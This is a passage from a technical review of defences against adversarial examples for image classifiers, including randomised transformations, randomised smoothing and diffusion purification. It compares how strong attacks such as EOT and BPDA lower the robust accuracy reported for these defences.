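In the first row, the network is 5.6 points more accurate on images attacked with PGD than on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy is also higher than clean accuracy, at 72.99% against 62.58%. A working attack cannot improve accuracy, since the attacker could leave the image unchanged. The TRADES results are less strange but still far above 58.09%, the accuracy under AutoAttack of the best RobustBench entry trained without additional images.

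The most likely explanation is that the attacks targeted only the classifier, and the denoiser then processed the result. Because the perturbations depend on the true label, the denoiser may also have learned to infer the label from them, as in label leaking with FGSM. That would explain why accuracy is lower with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which produces perturbations with a different pattern.

The developers expected their method to fail against BPDA and listed this as a limitation. An attacker would not need BPDA, because the U-Net is differentiable and PGD can run through both networks, as it did with the guided denoiser. Developers could also run the inner attack through both networks during training, so that each training example targets the complete system. The method would then amount to adversarial training of one larger network, and the fair baseline would be a plain classifier of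 the same total size.

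## Random transformations and noise

Randomised defences resize an image, delete some of its pixels or add noise, with new random choices each time. An attacker can't predict these choices but can average over them. When researchers carefully used this averaging to attack three defences that combined randomness with adversarial training, one was about as robust as adversarial training alone and two were less robust. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the model's prediction.

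### What randomness hides and what it leaves in place

Randomness makes an attack's gradients noisy, which EOT counters by averaging, but adversarial examples still exist. If T(x) is the random transformation of an image x and f(x) gives the classifier's logits, *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines the defended classifier by its average output:

F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

Although T is random, F is deterministic, so its decision boundary is fixed. If an image within the perturbation budget lies on the wrong side of that boundary, it stays there whatever value T takes. The randomness only forces the attacker to estimate F from samples.

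*Stochastic Security* also recommends using enough samples to estimate F accurately before counting an attack as successful. Suppose a defence classifies an image correctly 95% of the time, and an attack checks the answer once after each of 100 steps. Even if the steps have no effect, the chance of at least one error is 99.4%. If the attack stops at the first error, it returns an image that the defence still classifies correctly 95% of the time. The attacks in AutoAttack usually stop this way, so the suite can greatly overstate the robustness of a randomised defence.

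### Random resizing and activation pruning

Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning were two early randomised defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke both with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several random draws at each attack step. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that attackers hardly needed EOT. The earlier attack on random resizing reached 100% success using 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. Gao and colleagues matched this using 200 steps with one draw each, which takes 150 times fewer gradients. Against activation pruning, 500 steps with one draw each were enough.

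A long attack that makes a new random draw at each step already averages over the defence's randomness. Averaging over several draws within each step helped only when the randomness was strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images on the 0–1 scale and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradients per image. Attacks with ten draws in each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for attacks with one draw in each of 1,000 steps.

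### ME-Net

ME-Net (2019) deletes pixel values at random and estimates the missing ones from the rest. It treats the image as a matrix and assumes that a few simple patterns explain most of it. For example, if a matrix has the rows (100, 50) and (80, ?), and the second row is a multiple of the first, the missing value is 40. ME-Net trains the classifier on many such reconstructions of each image to make it less sensitive to small changes.

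The hybrid version also trains the classifier on adversarial examples. The inner attack is PGD with BPDA, which replaces the deletion and reconstruction with the identity function on the backward pass. It draws one new mask (the set of deleted pixels) at each step. The main white-box test used the same kind of attack, with several random restarts. Restarts don't replace averaging the gradient over several masks, because every step of every restart still follows a noisy gradient.

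Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step.

| Attack on ME-Net | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| PGD and BPDA, 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

The same ResNet-18 architecture keeps over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone. ME-Net had appeared to improve on adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was therefore at least eight percentage points lower. Tramèr and colleagues say this is probably because the attack used during training ignored most of the randomness and so produced weak training examples.

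They also looked for a better approximation than the identity function. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction step returned almost the same image it received, with the deleted pixels still missing, so the identity approximated that step well but not the whole process. However, an attack that used exact gradients through the mask and BPDA only for the reconstruction did slightly worse than one that used the identity for the whole process.

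Some of ME-Net's effect may be real. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the ordinarily trained classifier without deleting any pixels, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas such networks usually fall to about zero. Training on incomplete images seems to have made the classifier slightly more robust, though much less than adversarial training would have. A slower version of ME-Net, which takes about a second to reconstruct each image, kept 13% accuracy under the averaged attack. They did not test that version with adversarial training, which they estimated would take about ten years of processor time.

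### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference (2020) blends the input with other images before classifying it. For each input x, it draws images s₁ to s₁₅ that the network assigns to other classes, and averages the network's logits over the blends

x̃ₖ = 0.6x + 0.4sₖ

If an attacker raises a pixel by 8, the blended pixel rises by only 4.8. But blending shrinks the rest of the input by the same factor, so the adversarial change is as large relative to the input's own content as before. The developers also hoped that an adversarial change would work only close to the original image, so that moving far towards another image would break it.

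The strongest version used a network from interpolated adversarial training, which trains on blends of images as well as on attacked ones. Tramèr and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under different attacks:

| Mixing at inference | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | PGD on the network | 42.5% |
| Yes | PGD that ignores the mixing | 63.4% |
| Yes | The developers' adaptive attack | About 57% |
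| Yes | PGD through the mixing | 43.9% |

The developers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which can leave much of the budget unused. If nine of fifteen runs raise a pixel by 8 and six lower it by 8, the average change is only 1.6. If the attacker averages the gradients at each step instead, and the average stays positive, the pixel rises by the full 8. Tramèr and colleagues did this in an attack of only 50 steps, backpropagating through all fifteen blends and using new images at every step.

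The apparent gain of about 15 points shrank to 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues thought more steps or repeated attacks would probably reduce accuracy further, but did not run them because each step requires so much computation. Unlike ME-Net, the mixed defence did not fall below its baseline. Both rows of the comparison use the same trained network, so mixing at inference could not weaken what the network had learned.

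### Many random transformations

Later defences used more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), published in 2019, applies randomly selected blurs, colour changes, crops, noise and other operations in random order. Its developers reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. They tested it with BPDA, after training a small network to imitate each transformation on the backward pass.

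Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations made the attack weaker. They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with 40 PGD steps at 16/255. Accuracy was 52.3% with the trained imitations, 36.5% with the identity function, and 25.2% with exact gradients for every transformation that had them. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on inputs less than 11 pixels away, while a random crop can move pixels much farther.

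They then built a more robust version using transformations with usable gradients or smooth substitutes, and tuned the strength of each one automatically. They also designed a stronger attack. At each step, it does the following:

1. It draws several sets of transformations but keeps their order the same within the step, which makes the gradients agree more closely.
2. It averages the logits over these draws and computes the loss as the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.
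3. It gives less weight to gradients from the network's residual blocks than to those from the connections that skip them.
4. It combines the result with earlier gradients, using several momentum terms that forget the past at different rates.

The table gives the accuracy of the tuned defence without adversarial training.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
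| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On both datasets, AutoAttack was by far the weakest attack, although it is a standard minimum test for deterministic networks. On Imagenette, even ordinary EOT missed most of the adversarial examples. EOT's gradient estimate is unbiased, but with the usual cross-entropy loss it varied so much between draws that PGD made little progress.

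Sitawarin and colleagues next trained the defence adversarially, generating the training examples with 50 steps of their new attack. They compared it with deterministic networks trained with PGD or TRADES.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.10% | 0.00% | 95.41% | 0.00% |
| Random transformations only | 81.12% | 29.91% | 89.04% | 6.34% |
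| Random transformations and adversarial training | 80.69% | 41.30% | 88.83% | 8.68% |
| PGD adversarial training only | 81.90% | 45.30% | 78.25% | 37.10% |
| TRADES only | 81.26% | 46.89% | 87.43% | 33.19% |

Adversarial training raised the random defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.4 points. But the combination was 4.0 points below PGD adversarial training and 5.6 below TRADES, and its clean accuracy was also slightly lower. The evaluation used only 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The exact gaps are uncertain, but the table gives no evidence that the transformations helped adversarial training.

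On Imagenette, the hybrid gained almost nothing from adversarial training. The new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, so the 50 steps used in training produced weak examples. Training with 1,000 steps might work, but it required too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues to try. Ordinary adversarial training needs only about ten steps, so randomness greatly increases the computation needed for a strong inner attack.

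### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A better inner attack might not solve the problem, because of how developers keep a randomised defence accurate. Ordinary networks make more mistakes on transformed images, so developers train them on images that have gone through the random transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. A classifier F is invariant to a set of transformations t if

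F(t(x)) = F(x) for every t and every x

If applying a transformation never changes the output of the network F, an attacker can ignore the defence and attack F directly. The transformations protect the network less as it learns to handle them better.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple task with one input. The input x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier without a defence uses the sign of x. The defence adds to x a random number θ with a mean of 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the mean of θ, and a majority vote over many draws of θ then removes the remaining randomness.

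The table shows the results of their formulas for σ = 1 and an attacker who can change x by 0.5. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that remain correct under the attack, which is given in the last column.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
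| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random shift raises the share of correct answers that survive the attack by 3.5 points, but retraining and voting eliminate this gain. Accuracy under attack never rises above its original level. The defence appears to help only because it misclassifies some clean images, which the last column excludes. This is a good reason to report robust accuracy over all test images rather than only those the defence classifies correctly without an attack.

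Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks on Imagenette, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They fine-tuned a classifier on images processed with up to six of BaRT's transformations. With the defence applied, its accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise also gave less protection after fine-tuning, but still gave some.

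The proof covers only the simple task, but the argument extends naturally to hybrids. If a network learns to ignore both adversarial changes and random transformations, the only robustness left is from adversarial training. This fits the result for Mixup Inference, which was within two points of its base network. It does not explain why ME-Net did worse than adversarial training, but the weak inner attack helps explain that.

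Averaging also cannot help in the simple task, because the original boundary is already the best one. Deep networks, however, have irregular boundaries that can pass very close to an image. A majority vote over noisy copies of the image can smooth these boundaries, so the averaged classifier may be more robust than the original network, even though an attacker can estimate it.

### The cost of repeated tries

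Average accuracy understates the risk if an attacker can submit the same image many times and needs only one error. If a defence classifies an image correctly with probability p and makes new random choices each time, it is correct on all N tries with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.95, the chance of at least one error rises from 5% on one try to 64% over 20 tries.

If a defence makes new random choices for each query, an attacker can raise the chance of an error by submitting the same image repeatedly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor". If the developer instead makes the random choices once and keeps them for all later queries, an image with a 5% chance of causing an error still has that chance, but submitting it 20 times no longer increases it.

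An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested how repeated attack attempts affect randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The experiment classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, grouped them into separate votes, and compared the results with a version that reused the same noise every time. The random version became less accurate as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version kept its accuracy. Taking each vote over 100 copies reduced this loss of accuracy but did not remove it.

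The comparison covers only an attacker who resubmits the same image. An attacker who can change the image between tries can also search for errors in a deterministic classifier, so repeated queries can still do harm when the noise is fixed.

Fixing the noise also made little difference to accuracy under white-box PGD attacks when each vote used about five or more noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that smoothing's robustness comes from averaging several predictions near the image, not from making the noise unpredictable to the attacker.

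### DRIFT

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place four small filters in front of an ordinary pre-trained ImageNet classifier and choose one at random for each pass. Each filter has two convolutional layers and adds its output to the image. The classifier's weights do not change. Because attackers can average gradients over the random choices, Guesmi and Shafique try to make the gradients differ from one filter to another.

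They train the filters to keep clean accuracy high and to resist adversarial examples made on the classifier without filters. Two further loss terms push the gradients through different filters towards being perpendicular. For two filters with loss gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, the measure of agreement is

Γ = ( gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) )²

This is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Guesmi and Shafique argue that when Γ is low, an adversarial change made for one filter will seldom work on another.

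An attack can still target all the filters together when their gradients are perpendicular. For example, if the gradients through two filters are (3, 1) and (−1, 3), a small step along their sum, (2, 4), raises the loss through both. With four perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step along the sum raises each loss half as fast as a step of the same ℓ2 length along that filter's own gradient.

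For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they report 80.48% clean accuracy. Under 40 steps of PGD at 4/255, with gradients averaged over five draws, accuracy was 56.74%. Their appendix repeats the test with more draws:

| Draws per step | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.62% | 37.51% |
| 10 | 44.39% | 24.81% |
| 20 | 38.57% | 18.47% |

Increasing the number of draws from five to twenty lowers accuracy by 19 points at both budgets. The main result therefore comes from an attack that is too weak, and even 38.57% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An adversarially trained vision transformer of about the same size does better under attack, reaching 50.30% at 4/255 under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy of 74.10% is lower than DRIFT's.

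An attacker could also improve the attack simply by computing one gradient through each of the four filters at every step. This gives the exact average in only four passes, whereas five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time. The improved attack would show how much of the remaining 38.57% comes from sampling noise.

Most of the measured robustness depends on the gradients disagreeing. When Guesmi and Shafique left out the two terms that separate the gradients, accuracy under the adaptive attack was only 8.47%. They deny that DRIFT hides gradients, partly because its gradients matched the measured change in the loss after small changes to the image. But they used the same random filter choices to compute the gradients and to measure the change in loss, so the check shows only that the gradients are correct for those choices. It does not show that five draws give a reliable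 average.

Guesmi and Shafique emphasise accuracies of about 60% on a ResNet under attacks with BPDA, but the filters are differentiable, so the attacks don't need BPDA. With exact gradients, accuracy falls to 53.78% under PGD and 50.12% under AutoAttack, still with few draws. Most of their ResNet results for older defences are also multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images. An accuracy near 50% would then have a standard error of 3.6 points.

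A defence that picks one of four filters at random for each query is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If an attacker finds an image that fools the classifier through only one filter, each query has a 25% chance of success. Over 20 queries, the chance of at least one success is 99.7%.

### How randomised smoothing gives a proof

In their summary *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues report finding no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, except for randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the image, classifies them, and takes a majority vote. It can decline to answer if the vote is too close. The size of the majority gives a radius within which no attack can change the answer.

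Suppose the network assigns class A to a noisy copy of image x with probability p. An attacker adds a change δ of ℓ2 length r, which moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The proof finds the largest possible fall in the vote for A, whatever network is inside:

1. Among all sets of images that contain a noisy copy of x with probability p, find the set whose probability falls most when the noise moves by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, this is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
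2. Only the noise along δ matters for such a boundary, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative probability function of the standard normal distribution, the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
3. After the attack, the centre of the noise is closer to the boundary by r. The probability of A is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. A keeps its majority as long as this probability is above one half, which requires Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ to be positive.

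The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R = 0.32. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.32 can change the majority answer. The proof does not depend on gradients or on which attacks the developer has tried, so gradient obfuscation cannot inflate R.

The developer has to estimate p by sampling and use a cautious lower bound. Even if all 100 noisy copies in a sample receive label A, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius rises to about 0.95. These confidence levels hold only if the noise is independent of the image. If the developer reuses fixed noise and an attacker knows it, the attacker can choose an image based on that noise, and the guarantee no longer applies in this form.

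The radius is small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than five times the example's radius of 0.32. That radius guarantees protection against every ℓ∞ change only up to about 1.5/255. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at σ = 0.25 would require the network to misclassify no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. At σ = 1, it would need to classify only 96% correctly, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the whole range of pixel values.

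### Smoothing with adversarial training or a denoiser

The certificate is useful only if the network recognises noisy images, so developers have tried to make it better at this. In 2019, Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their inner attack targets the smoothed classifier by maximising

−ln E[p_y(x + δ + η)]

where η is the noise and p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The expectation averages over many noisy copies before taking the logarithm, whereas ordinary EOT takes the logarithm for each copy and then averages.

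Whether the attack averages before or after computing the loss affects which noisy copies influence it most. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.99 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. With ordinary EOT, the loss is 99 times as sensitive to the correct logit on the second copy, although the network already misclassifies that copy. If the attack averages the probabilities first, the loss is equally sensitive to the correct logit on both copies. Sitawarin and colleagues confirmed that averaging the probabilities first gave a stronger attack on random transformations than ordinary EOT, although their loss on averaged logits was stronger still.

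A developer can instead place a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and apply smoothing to the pair, so that p becomes the probability that the pair classifies a noisy copy correctly. The proof still holds because it makes no assumption about the system that receives the noisy copies. The denoiser only has to remove random noise of a known strength, which is easier than removing changes that an attacker has designed against it. If the denoiser works badly, the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

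For comparison with DRIFT, Guesmi and Shafique list certified accuracies on ImageNet for Salman and colleagues' method and for CAF, a 2024 method that uses adapters to make a classifier easier to certify. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing with adversarial training, ResNet-50 | CAF, ViT-B/16 |
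|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 71.8% |
| 1.0 | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.0% | 45.8% |
| 2.0 | 28.0% | 34.2% |
| 3.0 | 20.0% | 21.2% |

The newer method is almost 16 points ahead at the smallest radius but only about one point ahead at the largest. Part of the difference may come from the two methods' different architectures. DRIFT scores higher than both at every radius, with 71.96% at 0.5 and 30.51% at 3.0 for ViT-B/16. But its figures are accuracies under a particular attack, and a stronger attack could lower them. Guesmi and Shafique themselves point out that the certified figures are lower bounds that hold against every attack within the radius.

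On ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, so a certified radius of 3.0 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2/255. At that size, half the usual budget, these methods guarantee correct answers on about a fifth of the images. The adversarially trained transformer mentioned above classifies about half of them correctly under AutoAttack at the full budget, but without a guarantee.

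## Generative purification in front of a robust classifier

A generative purifier redraws an image to resemble the natural images a generative model has learned, then passes the result to a classifier. The generative model doesn't train on attacks, so it might also remove kinds of adversarial changes that its developers never considered. Purifiers based on diffusion models at first appeared to beat adversarial training. Stronger attacks then cut their accuracy sharply at the usual ℓ∞ budget, and under those attacks, adding a purifier made adversarially trained classifiers less robust. Training the purifier on adversarial examples has produced larger gains, but the main figures come from AutoAttack, which often overstates the robustness of randomised defences.

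### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Generative purification assumes that natural images fill a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and that adversarial examples lie just outside that part. A model that has learned which images are probable could then move an altered image back inside. The model needs only clean images for training, unlike a pixel denoiser trained on attacked ones, so developers can place it in front of an existing classifier without retraining either.

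PixelDefend, one of the two generative defences in the ICLR 2018 case study, uses a model that assigns a probability to each pixel value. It searches for the most probable image within ε of the input. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. It dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients vanish in the long computation and such attacks require a lot of compute. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

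Defense-GAN uses a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image. To classify an image x, it searches for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z) instead. Its developers attacked it by differentiating through this search. Even with no limit on how much they could change the image, they fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the low rate suggests that the gradients were unusable.

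Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images on MNIST. These examples needed an average ℓ2 change 1.46 times as large as those that fooled the undefended classifier. Restricting inputs to the generator's images therefore makes an attack somewhat harder but doesn't prevent it. Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy in practice depended on the imperfect search described earlier.

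### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build DiffPure, which processes each image as follows:

1. Choose a time t* between 0, which means no added noise, and 1, which means almost pure noise.
2. Shrink the image slightly and add Gaussian noise η in one step: x(t*) = √α·x + √(1 − α)·η, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
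3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in small steps. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure uses a diffusion time of t* = 0.1, which takes 100 denoising steps at a step size of 0.001. Adding noise and then removing it resembles smoothing with a denoiser, but DiffPure doesn't take the vote over many noisy copies that a certificate requires.

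With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. Diffusion models normally work with pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.063. Scaling the image by √α reduces this to 0.059. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times as large, so it almost completely hides the attack in any single pixel.

The noise that DiffPure adds doesn't hide an attack spread across the whole image. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by the full budget has an ℓ2 length of 3.3 after DiffPure shrinks the image, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The attack therefore moves the image by about ten standard deviations, for the same reason that a patterned change shifts a linear classifier's score far more than random noise does. DiffPure can still work if the denoiser replaces the pattern with natural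 detail, but an attacker who knows the denoiser can look for patterns that survive.

### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues give one theorem in favour of adding noise and another in favour of limiting it. According to the first, when clean and attacked images both receive noise up to time t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how much the two differ, never increases with t. This supports the idea that noise gradually removes the effect of an attack, but it doesn't give the size of the remaining difference at any particular t*.

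The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the original clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁·√(1/α − 1) + C₂·γ

where δ is the adversarial change, γ = −½ ln α, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C₂ on the largest output of the diffusion model. The last two terms grow with t*, so too much noise can destroy the content that identifies the class. But the bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the second term is at least 26, while the largest attack has a length of only about 3.5 on the same scale. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that purification brings the image closer to the original.

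Developers choose t* by experiment. Nie and colleagues found that as t* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They used 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found the same pattern with a stronger attack. Robust accuracy peaked at about 200 of the noise schedule's 1,000 steps, or t* = 0.2.

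### Why exact gradients are costly

The denoising steps are differentiable, but memory limits how many an attacker can differentiate through. Lee and Kim could manage at most 20 steps on a 40 GB GPU. Computing time is also an obstacle. An attack with 200 PGD iterations and 20 EOT draws per iteration needs 4,000 gradients for each image. If each gradient covers 100 denoising steps, this takes 400,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model.

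Nie and colleagues reduced memory use with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recompute the intermediate images instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solution carry over into it. They tested the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer and found that the error shrank with the step size. This confirmed the principle but didn't show that the gradients were accurate for a large network.

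Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. With five steps, the attack above would take 20,000 passes per image instead of 400,000. The attacker computes the gradient through the surrogate and tests the result on the full defence, much as in BPDA. The gradient is approximate, but the surrogate closely resembles the real process.

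### The original results and the 2023 re-evaluation

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% clean and 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The best adversarially trained network of that size in their comparison reached 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.93% robust accuracy, against 37.89% for adversarial training. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and 20 EOT draws on 512 images, so the 70.64% has a sampling error of about two points.

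They also looked for signs of gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 85.42%, much higher than the gradient-based attacks did. Using more than five EOT draws made no further difference under the ℓ∞ attack. Both results seemed reassuring. However, the table shows that the measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack, even for the same classifier and budget.

| Attack on DiffPure | Source of the gradients | Robust accuracy |
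|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Approximation | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

The third row is the original result, and the others come from Lee and Kim. Changing only the source of the gradients lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. The adjoint method also made the stable neural ODE block described earlier look more robust than it was. Lee and Kim found that the block's accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with adjoint gradients but 49.28% with full gradients, which is lower than the 53.69% of the network without the block.

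Part of DiffPure's apparent advantage came from randomness in the denoising. When Nie and colleagues made the reverse process deterministic, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They thought randomness made the defence itself stronger. Under Lee and Kim's attack, however, random denoising was only 7.6 points more accurate than a deterministic method at t* = 0.1 and slightly less accurate at t* = 0.2. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore probably came from noisy or inaccurate attack gradients.

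Some purifiers guide the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. This preserves the content of the image but can also preserve the attack. Lee and Kim tested two forms of guidance in a purifier called GDMP, one based on pixel differences and one on structural similarity:

| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
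| Pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance removes most of the robustness under the stronger attack, although under BPDA it appears to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) noted that developers of guided purifiers still lacked basic recommendations for evaluating and configuring them.

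Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that repeats the noising and denoising eight times, starts with small amounts of noise, and averages ten runs. On CIFAR-10, it kept 55.82% accuracy under PGD, nine points more than DiffPure. But an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, their purifier reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested, although the attack on the purifier used only 20 iterations.

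*Keep It Real* points out that Lee and Kim tested their purifier only with the attack they had designed for earlier ones. Its small ImageNet test, mentioned in the section on gradient obfuscation, used a simplified version with nine denoising steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 of 100 PGD iterations on images that the system had first classified correctly, or about 20% after counting its errors on clean images. One GPU could attack only 16 images a day. The heavy computation doesn't fully protect diffusion purifiers, because the transfer attack described earlier, which needs less computation and was built on a much smaller purifier, often fooled DiffPure.

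### Purification before a robust classifier

The obvious hybrid places a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues reported that this combination was more accurate under AutoAttack than either part alone. Lee and Kim repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, using PGD with EOT and five denoising steps in both the attack and the defence.

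| Adversarially trained classifier | No purification | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with synthetic images | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

Purification lowered accuracy in all four cases, by up to 16 points for the better classifier. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 behind a purifier at t* = 0.2 scored 50.43%. So at that noise level, putting a robust classifier behind the purifier instead of an ordinary one gained at most a few points, many fewer than the best robust classifier lost from purification.

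A likely reason is the mismatch described for rounding. The purifier adds noise several times larger than 8/255 and fills in new detail, so its output can easily lie outside the region that adversarial training protects, even without an attack. An attacker can also use the purifier to amplify a small change to the input before it reaches the classifier.

### Training the purifier on adversarial examples

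Developers can train the purifier to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, instead of making the classifier itself robust. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) took a purifier already trained on clean images and fine-tuned it on adversarial examples. They kept the classifier fixed, whereas the hybrid adversarial training discussed earlier updates both networks.

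The strongest version first adds Gaussian noise to an image, then makes four copies. Each copy hides a different quarter of the image in small square patches, and the purifier fills in the hidden parts. The defence assembles the final image only from these filled-in parts, so it never passes an original pixel to the classifier. If m is a mask, g the purifier and η the noise, the final image is

x̂ = Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) ⊙ g(mᵢ ⊙ (x + η))

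Here, mᵢ is 1 for the pixels that copy i keeps and 0 for those it hides. Fine-tuning then minimises

L = L_gen + 0.1·L_cls

where L_gen is the purifier's original loss, which rewards realistic images close to the input, and L_cls is the classifier's loss on the purified adversarial example. The second term matters because a purifier can remove an attack and still draw a convincing picture of the wrong class.

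The gains on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were large for two kinds of purifier: a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it.

| System with a WideResNet-28-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder purifier | 44.73% |
| The same with AToP | 59.18% |
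| GAN purifier | 59.57% |
| The same with AToP | 72.85% |
| Best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison | 65.24% |

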